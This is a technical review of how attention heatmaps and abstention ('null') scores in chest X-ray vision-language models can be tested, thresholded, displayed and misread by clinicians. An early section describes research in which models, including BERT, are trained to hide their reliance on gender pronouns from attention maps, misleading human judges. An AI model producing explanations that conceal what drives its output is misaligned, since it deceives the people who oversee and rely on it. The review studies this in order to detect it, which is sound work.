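Researchers have argued about whether attention weights explain a model's output since 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. As Akula and Zhu (2022) recount in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights in text models often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much a small change in each input would alter the output. Jain and Wallace also found that they could put very different attention weights into a trained model and get the same prediction.

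In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) objected to the second finding. They argued that it is unsurprising for several sets of weights to give the same prediction, since there are countless possible sets, and that nobody would have relied on weights the model never produces. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*, which examines when attention can count as a plausible explanation. They trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original model but with attention as different as possible from the original. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one wrong.

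Pruthi and colleagues provide stronger evidence against trusting the weights, because their models produce the misleading attention themselves. They chose words that a model needed for its task and added a penalty to the loss for attending to them:

$$-\lambda\ln(1-A)$$

A is the total attention on the chosen words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one task, the language model BERT had to identify the gender of a biography's subject, which the researchers had labelled using only the pronouns. Without the penalty, BERT gave the pronouns 80.8% of its attention. With it, that share fell below 0.001%, but accuracy stayed at 99.9%. A version given the text without the pronouns reached only 72.8%, so the penalized model must still have been using them.

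The models used these words while giving them little attention in at least two ways. A recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, passed the information to neighbouring words before the attention step. It still classified more than 99% of biographies correctly after the researchers set the attention on the pronouns to zero. A simpler network, which could not pass information between words, learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, which compensated for their small attention weights.

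The manipulated attention also misled people. Three graduate students judged whether gender had influenced a model's guess that someone was a surgeon or a physician. They said it had for 66% of predictions when the original model's attention was highlighted and for none when the manipulated model's was, although both models relied on gender.

These models learned to hide attention because the penalty encouraged it, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training has the same effect. The "No Attn" model has no such penalty, but a developer could accidentally create a similar incentive by rewarding high null scores on normal sentences. Training could then produce blank maps even though the X-ray still determined the output.

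Wiegreffe and Pinter's position is somewhat persuasive for GLoRIA, which has only one attention step between text and image. Its weights accurately describe how the model mixes the regions into a word's summary, and a high null score means that the summary puts little weight on the regions. The objections of Jain and Wallace and of Pruthi and colleagues apply when a user also concludes that the final result did not depend on the X-ray.

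### Tests that change the input or the model

A developer can test whether the image affected the output in a particular case by changing something and comparing the outputs. The choice of change determines which route from the image to the output is tested. For the "No Attn" model, the output to compare is how well the X-ray matches the sentence relative to other sentences.

| Change | What it means if the output stays the same |
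|---|---|
| Replace the X-ray with another patient's | The differences between the two images have little effect by any route |
| Hide one region | The model does not need that region, though another may supply the same information |
| Remove the null token and rescale the region weights to sum to 1 | The null token has little effect on the result |
| Keep the null score but replace the regions' contribution with its average over many X-rays | The specific content of the regions has little effect, though the image may still act through the null score |

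Replacing the X-ray is the most direct way to test whether the model used it, but the new X-ray should differ in the finding that the sentence describes. Otherwise, the output could stay the same because both patients have, for example, an effusion. McInerney and colleagues don't report removing the null token from the trained model, or changing the X-ray to see whether the output stays the same when the null score is high.

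Hiding part of an X-ray with a black rectangle may change the model's output simply because normal X-rays contain nothing like it. The test therefore needs either a control, such as a rectangle of the same size elsewhere in the image, or a more realistic edit.

### A causal test on chest X-rays

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used realistic edits to test whether heatmaps show what a model relied on. They took X-rays with annotated findings from three datasets, including Chest ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, and asked six vision-language models, "Is there evidence of [attribute] in the image?" They kept a case only if it passed three checks:

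1. The model answered correctly.
2. The answer changed after an image-editing model, RadEdit, removed the finding from the annotated boxes.
3. The answer stayed the same after RadEdit edited the area outside the boxes.

The model demonstrably needed the annotated region in the remaining cases, 1,880 for direct answers and 2,060 for answers with step-by-step reasoning. Xiong and colleagues then tested whether 11 existing heatmap methods and their own method, MedFocus, would highlight that region. The table gives the average IOU for direct answers.

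| Method | Chest ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention of the best single head | 15.9% | 6.9% | 14.3% |
| Attention combined across layers (rollout) | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| Hiding small squares in turn (occlusion) | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

Gradient-weighted attention covered practically all of the annotated area (recall of at least 99.9%) with low precision, so its boxes must have taken in almost the whole picture. Although it looks better than plain attention, its IOU is roughly what a user would get by highlighting everything. The best single attention head had a lower IOU than that on all three datasets.

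The conversion from heatmaps to boxes was partly responsible, because it kept only the brightest 10% of nonzero pixels. When Xiong and colleagues tuned this cut-off for each model, the average IOU of the single head rose from 14.0% to 25.3%, which is still about what highlighting the whole image would score.

MedFocus makes its map by locating 11 parts of the anatomy, blacking out each one and some left-right pairs, and measuring how much the probability of the original answer falls. The part with the largest effect becomes the explanation. As a control, Xiong and colleagues blacked out an area of the same size elsewhere. The average probability of the original answer was 0.22 with the selected part hidden and 0.57 with the control area hidden, so most of the effect came from the location of the hidden area.

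The comparison somewhat favours MedFocus. The benchmark defines the right region as one whose removal changes the answer, which is close to what MedFocus measures. MedFocus also uses Chest ImaGenome's own anatomical regions, which may help explain its large lead on that dataset. On VinDr-CXR, it was only slightly better than occlusion.

For every model, dataset and answering mode, about two thirds or more of the correct answers failed the checks on the annotated region. Gemma3-4B answered 84.7% of the Chest ImaGenome questions correctly in direct mode, but only 3.0% of all the questions passed the checks. Each question asks about a finding that annotators had marked as present, so the right answer appears to be "yes" every time. If so, a model that always said "yes" would answer every question correctly without using the image. Other failures may have different causes, such as an imperfect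 edit or a model that also used evidence outside the boxes.

Xiong and colleagues did not test null scores, but a developer could use their checks to do so. For the "No Attn" model, the developer could use RadEdit to remove an effusion from an X-ray and see whether the edited X-ray matches "There is a pleural effusion" less well. If the match drops sharply, the model was using the image, whatever the null score was. The developer could then compare the original null scores of X-rays where the match dropped with the scores of those where it did not. This would show whether a high null score ever indicates that the image was not used.

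## Turning the score into a decision to withhold the map

The null score ranges from 0 to 1, but a program must either show a map or withhold it. The simplest rule is a threshold, such as withholding every map with a null score above 0.7. McInerney and colleagues proposed using the score to withhold maps but did not test a threshold, so it is unclear how many wrong maps such a rule would remove and how many good ones it would hide. Research on selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer, offers ways to measure both.

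### Coverage and selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, pair a classifier with a selection function g that equals 1 if the program accepts a case and 0 if it rejects it. If ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and E means the average over all cases, then

$$\text{coverage}=E[g],\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{E[\ell g]}{E[g]}$$

For attention maps, coverage is the share of cases in which the program shows a map, and selective risk is the error rate among those maps. A map counts as an error if it highlights the wrong place or if nothing in the image matches the text.

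The table lists ten invented cases in order of null score. In each row, the last three columns give the results if the program shows that row's map and every map above it.

| Null score | What the map would show | Coverage | Selective risk | Good maps withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Right place | 10% | 0% | 5 of 6 |
| 10% | Right place | 20% | 0% | 4 of 6 |
| 15% | Right place | 30% | 0% | 3 of 6 |
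| 25% | Wrong place | 40% | 25% | 3 of 6 |
| 35% | Right place | 50% | 20% | 2 of 6 |
| 50% | Right place | 60% | 17% | 1 of 6 |
| 60% | Nothing matches | 70% | 29% | 1 of 6 |
| 75% | Right place (small lesion) | 80% | 25% | 0 of 6 |
| 90% | Nothing matches | 90% | 33% | 0 of 6 |
| 97% | Nothing matches | 100% | 40% | 0 of 6 |

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. For these results, the curve stays at 0% up to a coverage of 30%, jumps to 25%, falls to 17% at a coverage of 60% and ends at 40%. If the null score were unrelated to map quality, the curve would stay near 40%. A perfect ranking would keep it at 0% until the program had shown all six good maps.

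The curve depends only on the order of the cases, so a null score of 70% doesn't have to mean a 70% chance that the map is wrong, as long as worse maps tend to get higher scores.

In ordinary classification every case has a right answer, so higher coverage is better, but some sentences should never get a map. In the cleaned Chest ImaGenome data, about 64% of sentence entries had no box. If a program showed maps for 80% of those entries, at least 55% of the maps would be wrong, however well it ranked the entries.

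### What each error costs

If the program withholds a good map of a real lesion, the doctor may take longer to find the lesion or may miss it. If it shows a map when nothing matches, the doctor may search the wrong area or believe the patient has a finding that isn't there.

Selective risk counts only the second kind of error and misplaced highlights. In the invented example, a developer could report a selective risk of 0% by showing three maps, but the program would then withhold half of the good ones. The share of good maps withheld therefore matters just as much, especially for small lesions, where a map can help a doctor most.

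The best threshold depends on how bad it is to show a wrong map compared with withholding a good one. Suppose the first is a loss of r and the second a loss of 1. The total loss is then 2r for showing eight maps, r + 1 for showing six, and 3 for showing three. Showing eight maps is best if r is below 1, six if r is between 1 and 2, and three if r is above 2. More generally, a program should show a map if the probability that it is wrong is below 1/(1 + r).

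*Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) traces this kind of cost-based threshold to Chow, who introduced the option to reject a case. El-Yaniv and Wiener later argued that the cost of rejection is often too hard to quantify, and studied the tradeoff between risk and coverage instead. Their objection seems to apply to radiology, where a misleading map for a collapsed lung is much more serious than one for an old rib fracture.

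### Setting the threshold

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to set a threshold that don't require stating costs. A developer can set a maximum risk and look for the greatest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk.

To reach a target coverage, such as showing 60% of maps, the developer collects null scores from a sample of cases and sets the threshold at the 60th percentile. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls this step coverage-calibration. It requires no labels, but it doesn't measure how many of the shown maps are wrong. To measure that, the developer needs validation cases that the model did not see in training, in which an expert has marked the correct region or recorded that there is none.

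Geifman and El-Yaniv's method for reaching a target risk sorts labelled cases by confidence, tries a cut-off in the middle and counts the errors among the accepted cases. It uses that count to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is below the target, the method tries a looser cut-off; otherwise, it tries a stricter one.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, with a network that misclassified about 6.5% of the images. Using roughly 5,000 labelled images, they set a cut-off to keep the error rate below 1% with a probability of 99.9%. On a separate set of images, the network answered 78.6% of the time and was wrong in 0.92% of those cases.

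Small validation sets allow only weak guarantees. Suppose a threshold keeps 25 of the 50 maps that McInerney and colleagues' radiologist rated, and all 25 are good. The true error rate could still be as high as 11%, because a program with that error rate would produce 25 good maps in a row about 5% of the time. Trying several thresholds on the same cases weakens the guarantee further.

### When the threshold stops working

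These guarantees assume that future cases resemble the validation cases and that the model stays the same. A finer image grid breaks this assumption because it lowers the null score even when the match between text and image is unchanged.

A change in the attention temperature can have a larger effect. If the null logit is 8 and all 361 regions have a logit of 0, the null score is 89%. Doubling the temperature halves the null logit to 4 and lowers the null score to 13%. A program with a threshold of 50% would then show a map that it used to withhold for the same X-ray and sentence.

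The patient mix affects the error rate among shown maps even if the model treats each kind of case the same way. Suppose a threshold lets through 90% of good maps and 30% of bad ones. That error rate is 18% in a hospital where 60% of all maps are good, but 57% in one where only 20% are. A hospital that mostly scans healthy people would therefore need a stricter threshold than one that mostly treats lung disease.

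Images from a new hospital can also disrupt the ranking itself. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) examines artificial changes to the data and a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system. As the data changed more, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what a perfect ranking would achieve, so the classifiers no longer reliably kept the easy cases. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) calls such input changes an underexplored problem for selective classification.

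Neither moving the threshold nor rescaling the scores can fix a bad ranking. In the experiments in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, adjusting the temperature of the final probabilities made them match the true error rates much better but did not help the classifier choose which cases to reject. A developer who moves a null token to a new hospital should therefore redraw the risk-coverage curve before choosing a new threshold.

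### Withholding flat maps

Entropy is the most obvious alternative to the null score, because a program can calculate it for any attention map without an added token. The program would withhold maps whose weight is spread almost evenly.

The chest X-ray results give little support for this rule. In every GLoRIA variant that learned from real sentences, the average entropy was only slightly higher for abnormal cases than for all cases. For the "No Attn" model, the averages were 5.855 and 5.849. A program that withheld the flattest maps would therefore tend to hide slightly more of the maps that doctors need.

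Entropy may work better in some models. In the variant trained only on abnormal sentences, McInerney and colleagues found that more concentrated maps tended to match the boxes better on all the localization measures, and they suggested studying this further. Even there, a concentrated map could highlight the wrong region, and a correct map of a finding that affects both lungs should be spread out.

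### Using the model's confidence

A program could also withhold the map whenever the model is unsure of its answer. Rejecting inputs the model is unsure about works well for avoiding wrong answers. When Geifman and El-Yaniv accepted the 60% of ImageNet photographs with the highest class probabilities, the error rate was about 10%. The error rate was more than 20% when they instead accepted the 60% whose outputs varied least as they randomly switched off parts of the network.

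A confident answer can still come with a bad explanation. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that estimates the chance that a football shot becomes a goal. For 1,050 shots, people saw the players' positions, the model's estimate and a chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered that estimate. Five people rated each explanation, and the researchers counted those with an average rating below 3 out of 5 as low quality.

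The model's confidence separated good explanations from bad ones with an AUROC of 46%, slightly worse than chance. Stradiotti and colleagues also trained REX, a classifier that uses the explanation, two automatic measures of its quality, and examples rated by people. REX reached 64%. In another test, which used simulated ratings, the model judged from brain signals whether a person was asleep. Confidence had an AUROC of only 24% there, so the explanations tended to be worse when the model was more confident.

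These experiments used tables of numbers and a different explanation method, so the figures may not carry over to attention maps. But the experiments show that a developer shouldn't assume that confidence in an answer also applies to its explanation. The 64% figure also suggests that judging explanations is hard even for a classifier trained to do it.

### Maps that can be dark everywhere

Park and colleagues avoid part of the problem by changing what the map measures. Their model, RadZero, calculates the cosine similarity between the text and each image patch, multiplies it by a learned factor and applies the logistic function to each patch separately. A cosine of zero gives 0.5. RadZero still uses a softmax to combine the patches into an image summary, but it draws the map from the values before the softmax, so every patch can be dark at once.

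RadZero also uses the image summary to calculate an overall probability that the text and image match. This probability was 0.072 for "There is atelectasis" on the normal X-ray whose map stayed dark. On an X-ray with fluid on the right, "There is left effusion" had a probability of 0.125 and a dark map, while "There is right effusion" had a probability of 0.946 and a bright area in the correct place.

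However, the map can light up for a sentence when a doctor would want it to stay dark. "There is no atelectasis" had a probability of 0.921 on the normal X-ray, and both lungs lit up. This is reasonable for a measure of similarity, because the sentence is true of that image. But a doctor could mistake the bright lungs for a finding, so a program would need a separate rule for negative sentences.

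Park and colleagues tested RadZero and CARZero on the same 1,704 X-rays, 458 of which showed pneumothorax. RadZero's maps reached a pixel AUROC of 94.7%, well above CARZero's attention weights but only about two points above its raw logits, so most of the gain over the attention weights could come from avoiding the softmax. This measure pools pixels from affected and unaffected X-rays, so it does not show how often the map would stay blank on an unaffected X-ray.

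The fixed scale still requires choosing thresholds. To outline regions, Park and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.7 for findings and 0.4 for parts of the anatomy. The 0.4 cut-off accepts patches whose similarity to the text is slightly negative. In an example with calcifications (small mineral deposits), the map marked the right spots, but the overall probability was only 0.45. Park and colleagues attribute the low probability to the weighted sum over patches, which dilutes small bright spots. A program that required a probability of at least 0.5 would have withheld this correct map.

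### Training with text that matches nothing

Developers can also train a model on examples with nothing to highlight. *GRES* (2023) introduced this for generalised referring expression segmentation, in which a model outlines the objects in a photograph that a phrase describes. The phrase may match several objects, one or none, and each example has a label for whether any object matches.

*GREx* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset for this task with 259,859 phrases, including 34,537 that match nothing in the image. Annotators who could write anything often chose easy phrases, such as "dog" for a picture without a dog, so the researchers required each of these phrases to relate to the image. "The kid in blue" is acceptable if the picture shows children but none of them wears blue. A similar test for a chest X-ray model would be "left effusion" on an image that shows only a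 right effusion.

Ding and colleagues report a separate accuracy for each of the two serious errors. No-target accuracy is the share of unmatched phrases for which the model returns nothing, and target accuracy is the share of matched phrases for which it returns something, whether or not the location is right. They compared four ways for their model to decide how many boxes to draw.

| Method | No-target accuracy | Target accuracy |
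|---|---|---|
| The same number of boxes every time | 0% | 100% |
| Plain threshold on the output | 32.03% | 99.98% |
| Classifier trained to detect a missing target | 60.29% | 97.41% |
| Classifier trained to count the targets | 56.37% | 96.32% |

A model that always draws the same number of boxes must always return something. The trained classifiers recognized nearly twice as many unmatched phrases (those that matched nothing) as the plain threshold did, and wrongly rejected about 3% to 4% of the matched ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the plain threshold, which the researchers tuned for the overall quality of the boxes. A stricter threshold would have rejected more unmatched phrases, but also some matched ones. Even the best method returned a box for about 40% of the unmatched phrases.

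*Latent Expression Generation for Referring Image Segmentation and Grounding* (2025) comes closest to training a null token with labels. It adds an "empty token" that gathers information from the image and text encoder through attention, and trains the token's output to indicate whether the target is missing. The "No Attn" vector is trained without such labels. For chest X-rays, a developer could take no-target examples from negative sentences and from sentences that name the wrong side.

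### A register as a reference level

*OccamToken* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an added token to set a cut-off in a working system, though its purpose is to speed up vision-language models. These models are slow because they divide a picture into hundreds or thousands of patches. OccamToken discards the patches that are least useful to the model.

OccamToken first adds a register to the trained image encoder, using the method of Jiang and colleagues. Many of these encoders have a summary token that attends to all the patches. OccamToken keeps a patch if the summary token attends to it at least λ times as much as to the register, where the developer chooses the constant λ. Inside the language model, it then compares the highest attention each patch receives from any word of the question with the average attention the register receives from all the words, using a second constant.

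The number of patches therefore varies with the image and the question. For one kitchen photograph, the first step reduced 576 patches to 256. The second step kept 9 patches for a question about the colour of a knife and 17 for one about whether there were refrigerators to the left of the stove.

Within one attention head, the comparison has a useful property. The patch and the register share the same softmax denominator, which cancels:

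$$a_j\ge\lambda a_0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s_j\ge s_0+\ln\lambda$$

Whether a patch passes depends only on its own logit and the register's, not on the number of other patches. With λ = 0.045, a patch can pass with a logit up to 3.1 below the register's.

A chest X-ray model could use the same comparison to decide whether to show a word's map, showing it only if the strongest region had at least λ times the weight of the null token. This would prevent a slight match everywhere from being treated as a strong match in one place, which can happen with a threshold on the null score. No known study has tried this rule.

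OccamToken performs well at its own task. With LLaVA-NeXT, it cut 2,880 patches to about 40 on average and kept 93.8% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 83.4% for a method that keeps a fixed number of patches. A test on Qwen3-VL shows that the register accounts for only part of this performance.

| How the program chooses patches | Accuracy kept with 22.2% of patches | Accuracy kept with 11.1% of patches |
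|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of patches | 93.1% | 88.7% |
| Cut-off based on the mean score | 94.9% | 90.7% |
| Cut-off based on the register | 95.6% | 92.0% |

Letting the number of patches vary gained about two percentage points, and using the register as the reference gained another 0.7 to 1.3.

Li and colleagues also had to tune the constants, using 50 to 100 samples to find out how many patches each setting would keep. For the first constant they chose 0.01 to 0.02 with 576 patches and 0.04 to 0.05 with 2,880. To keep about 160 patches, they had to set the second constant to 1.08 when the first was 0.01, to 0.62 when it was 0.025, and to 1.3 when it was 0.05. A null token can provide a reference level, but the developer still has to decide how far above or below it to set the cut-off.

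### What a fair comparison would need

No known study compares these signals on the same maps. The published results are based on different models, images and definitions of an error, so they can't be used to determine which signal is best for deciding when to withhold a map.

A fair test would start with one trained model, because changing the model changes the maps as well as the signal. A single pass through the "No Attn" model gives the null score, the entropy, the local similarity between text and image, and the logit of the strongest region. A developer could add a no-target classifier by training a small network on the model's existing vectors. The test should also include a simple rule that withholds the map if the sentence contains a word such as "no".

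Radiologists would need to label each case as having a good map, a misplaced map or nothing to highlight. The cases should include true sentences, sentences that name the wrong side and sentences that describe findings the patient doesn't have. The developer should use the same number of labelled cases to set each signal's threshold, then fix the thresholds before testing them on new patients, including some from another hospital.

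A comparison of signals should hold coverage equal and report the selective risk along with the share of good maps withheld for small and large lesions. Repeating it over several training runs would show whether a signal's advantage depends on one lucky model. The comparison also needs enough cases. If a program shows half of 1,000 maps and 20% of those shown are wrong, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way. With 50 maps instead of 1,000, it is about 16 points, which is too wide to tell a useful signal from a mediocre one.

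## How the score saturates and is misread on screen

A null score helps a doctor only if the display makes its meaning clear. McInerney and colleagues built an interface for their radiologist that showed the null score as a patch in the corner of the X-ray. The patch was often too faint to notice, or so strong that the heatmap vanished. The radiologist then gave the map the lowest marks.

### How the display affected the ratings

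The rating instructions made low marks for a faint map almost inevitable, because the recall marks, which were meant to measure coverage, also depended on brightness. A map without a strong highlight belonged in the lowest band, 0–20%, even if its slightly brighter area was in the right place. A map that covered the region "with not too much intensity" belonged in the 40–60% band, and only a bright highlight could reach 80–100%. The printed instructions do not mention the corner patch.

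A high null score could therefore lower a map's rating just by dimming the map. Suppose high null scores make 10 of the 50 rated maps too dim to see, and each is rated 1. The other 40 have null scores near zero and ratings that average 3, with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between null score and rating is then −0.67, even if all 10 dim maps had their strongest weights in the right place.

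McInerney and colleagues warn that some of the negative correlations with the ratings may mostly reflect this display problem. The correlations with IOU and abnormality don't have this weakness, because a program calculated them without anyone looking at the screen.

The display may also have made the "No Attn" model look worse than it was. If five of the 50 maps got a 1 because of the corner patch but would otherwise have earned a 3, the model's average was 0.2 points too low. The patch could also have undermined the blinding by letting raters identify the "No Attn" model, if no other model's maps had one. Repeating the ratings without the patch, and with every map drawn at a readable brightness, would address both problems.

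### How quickly the map disappears

At a null score of 90%, the 361 regions share the remaining 10%, so their average weight is 0.00028. The null token's weight is more than 3,000 times as large. If the program uses one colour scale for the map and the patch, with the largest weight at the top, the map turns black.

The table shows this for a map with even weights. A typical screen has 256 brightness levels, from 0 (black) to 255.

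| Null score | Weight of each region | Patch compared with one region | Brightness of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28% | 0.28% | Equal | 255 |
| 1% | 0.27% | 3.6 times | 70 |
| 3% | 0.27% | 11 times | 23 |
| 10% | 0.25% | 40 times | 6 |
| 50% | 0.14% | 361 times | 1 |
| 90% | 0.028% | 3,249 times | 0 |

At a null score of 10%, the map is nearly black, although the image still has 90% of the attention. A doctor could hardly distinguish that display from one with a null score of 90%. When the null score is below 0.28%, the patch is dimmer than the average region and easy to miss. The map and the patch are both easy to see only when the score is between roughly 0.3% and 3%.

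McInerney and colleagues do not specify their colour scale, but they explain that the map in their example is invisible because its weights are small compared with the null token's. If they used a shared scale like this one, a vanished heatmap doesn't prove that the null score was close to 1, because a moderate score would also have made the map vanish. Some scores may still have been close to 1, where small gradients make it hard for training to lower them.

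### Choosing a colour scale

The obvious repair is to leave the null token out of the colour scale and divide each map by its own largest weight. This makes the map visible again but removes the sign of abstention. The division cancels the factor 1 − a₀ by which the null token dims a word's map:

$$\frac{a_j}{\max_k a_k}=\frac{(1-a_0)\,p_j}{(1-a_0)\,\max_k p_k}=\frac{p_j}{\max_k p_k}$$

After rescaling, a word with a null score of 99% has the same heatmap as it would without a null token. Rescaling a sentence map likewise hides how little of the whole sentence's attention weight remained on the image.

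Some programs also set the lowest weight to black, which exaggerates small differences. If the weights range only from 0.025% to 0.030%, the picture still runs from black to the brightest colour. The average "No Attn" map is nearly flat, so this scaling could easily make it look like a confident finding.

A percentile scale assigns the brightest colour by rank. With the cutoff at the 98th percentile, about seven of the 361 image regions always get that colour. This prevents a single extreme region from darkening the rest of the map, but it hides the null score just as thoroughly.

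An absolute scale gives a weight the same colour in every image. Larchenko and colleagues published two robot attention maps whose brightness cannot be compared, because one uses a percentile scale and the other uses an absolute scale that reaches its top colour at four times an even share of attention.

The table compares these scales using a map of 361 regions. Without a null token, one region would have 10% of the weight and the other 360 would share the rest equally. The table gives the brightness of the strong region first, then that of the others, as a percentage of the maximum.

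| Colour scale | Null score 0% | Null score 90% | Null score 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the null token | 100% / 2.5% | 1.1% / 0.03% | 0.1% / almost 0% |
| Each map's own maximum | 100% / 2.5% | 100% / 2.5% | 100% / 2.5% |
| Absolute, with the top at four times an even share | 100% / 23% | 90% / 2.3% | 9% / 0.2% |

Of the scales here, only the absolute scale keeps the strong region visible at a null score of 90% and dims it at 99%. But the same brightness on this scale can still mean two different things. A region with 1% of the total attention could have 10% of the attention on the image at a null score of 90%, or 1% at a null score of 0%. The doctor would need to see the null score separately to tell these cases apart.

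Rescaling is also common in medical imaging models that have no null tokens. *An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer* (2026) describes heatmaps normalized to a range of 0 to 1 to show relative intensity, and calls the areas with higher values "hotspots". If a program rescales each map separately in this way, even a weak map gets a hotspot.

### Four possible misreadings

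No known study has asked doctors how they interpret a high null score or a map blanked out because of one. At least four misunderstandings seem likely.

A blank map sometimes means the X-ray is normal, since normal cases tended to have higher null scores. But the map may also be blank because the model could not locate a real finding, or because the colour scale hid a good map.

A study of software that draws boxes around suspected lesions offers some evidence of this misreading. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with simulated AI boxes and again without boxes at least two weeks later. Twelve images showed a lesion but had no box in either session. One radiologist read eight of these correctly in the session without AI but only two in the session with AI, where a missing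 box suggested that the AI had found no lesion. The same radiologist's accuracy on 48 lesion-free images without boxes rose from 64.6% to 97.9% with AI, as one would expect if the radiologist took a missing box as a sign that the lungs were clear.

The other two radiologists did slightly better on the twelve lesions in the AI session, so the misreading is not universal. With three readers and twelve images, the study can't show how common it is. The researchers had told the readers that the AI's sensitivity was 80%, meaning it misses one lesion in five, but this warning evidently didn't help the radiologist who missed ten of the twelve.

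A doctor could mistake a blank map for a software failure, because the dark overlay could look like an image that did not load. The doctor might then reload the page or ignore the tool, and would miss a correct signal that the sentence has no matching region.

In McInerney and colleagues' example, the corner patch is at the bottom right of the picture. X-rays appear mirrored, so this is the patient's lower left side, where a small effusion could be. The patch could therefore look like either a real finding or one of the mistaken corner highlights that the null token is meant to prevent.

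The null score is a share of attention, but a score of 90% on a screen looks like a 90% chance that the map is wrong. To turn the score into a probability of error, a developer would have to collect many maps with similar scores, have experts judge them, and count the errors.

A low null score does not show that the model is right. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, examined 1,528 heatmaps from three chest X-ray classifiers. When a classifier named the wrong condition, its heatmap often fell on a real abnormality. In one classifier, 51.4% of the missed findings were "attentive" misses, in which the heatmap pointed to the finding but the classifier did not report it. These heatmaps came from a gradient-based method rather than attention, but a well-placed attention map could give the same false reassurance.

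### How clinicians respond to heatmaps

A program that shows unreliable maps depends on users to recognize them. The largest experiment on this question suggests that users often don't. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

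Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see the predictions with or without heatmaps. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

| AI model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

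The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of them, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted bones outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

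The participants were not radiologists, who might notice a misplaced highlight more readily. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% did not know AI models could be systematically biased, so many were also unprepared for this kind of error. Even so, the result weakens the case for showing every map and leaving the doctor to judge it.

Heatmaps do not reliably help even when the AI is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The last increase was not statistically significant.

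*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports more favourable results. With heatmaps, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about 25%. However, they always saw the heatmaps on their second reading of the same 912 images, so familiarity with the images could explain part of both improvements.

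*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reviewed 13 studies of how various kinds of explanation affect clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Withholding a doubtful map therefore probably does less harm than developers might assume.

Adding a percentage does not solve the problem. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed 94 radiographers and students X-rays of arms and hands, then a heatmap, and finally the AI's diagnosis with its percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, and not for students on examinations that showed an injury or disease. Participants' trust in the AI fell during the study, but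 its errors still influenced them.

### How people respond when an AI declines to answer

A program can also withhold its output and tell the user that it has done so. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* with 198 people recruited online, who judged whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. The AI had deferred all 80 photographs to a human because it was unsure, and the researchers chose them so that its own prediction was right for half of them.

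Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with the notice alone. The published averages imply about 59% for the notice and prediction together, so adding the doubtful prediction removed most of the notice's benefit.

Compared with no message, a wrong AI prediction lowered participants' accuracy by 8.7 points, while a correct one raised it by 5.1. Photographs that were difficult for people tended to be difficult for the AI too, so participants were least sure of themselves when the AI was most likely to mislead them. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the notice helped because it made people concentrate harder, but they did not test this. They also doubt that the results would hold for other tasks.

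A medical experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, had a less reassuring result. In it, 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, first for three patients without AI and then for six with it. One group saw all of the AI's predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones.

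The table compares decisions about the conditions for which the program would withhold its prediction.

| Measure | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
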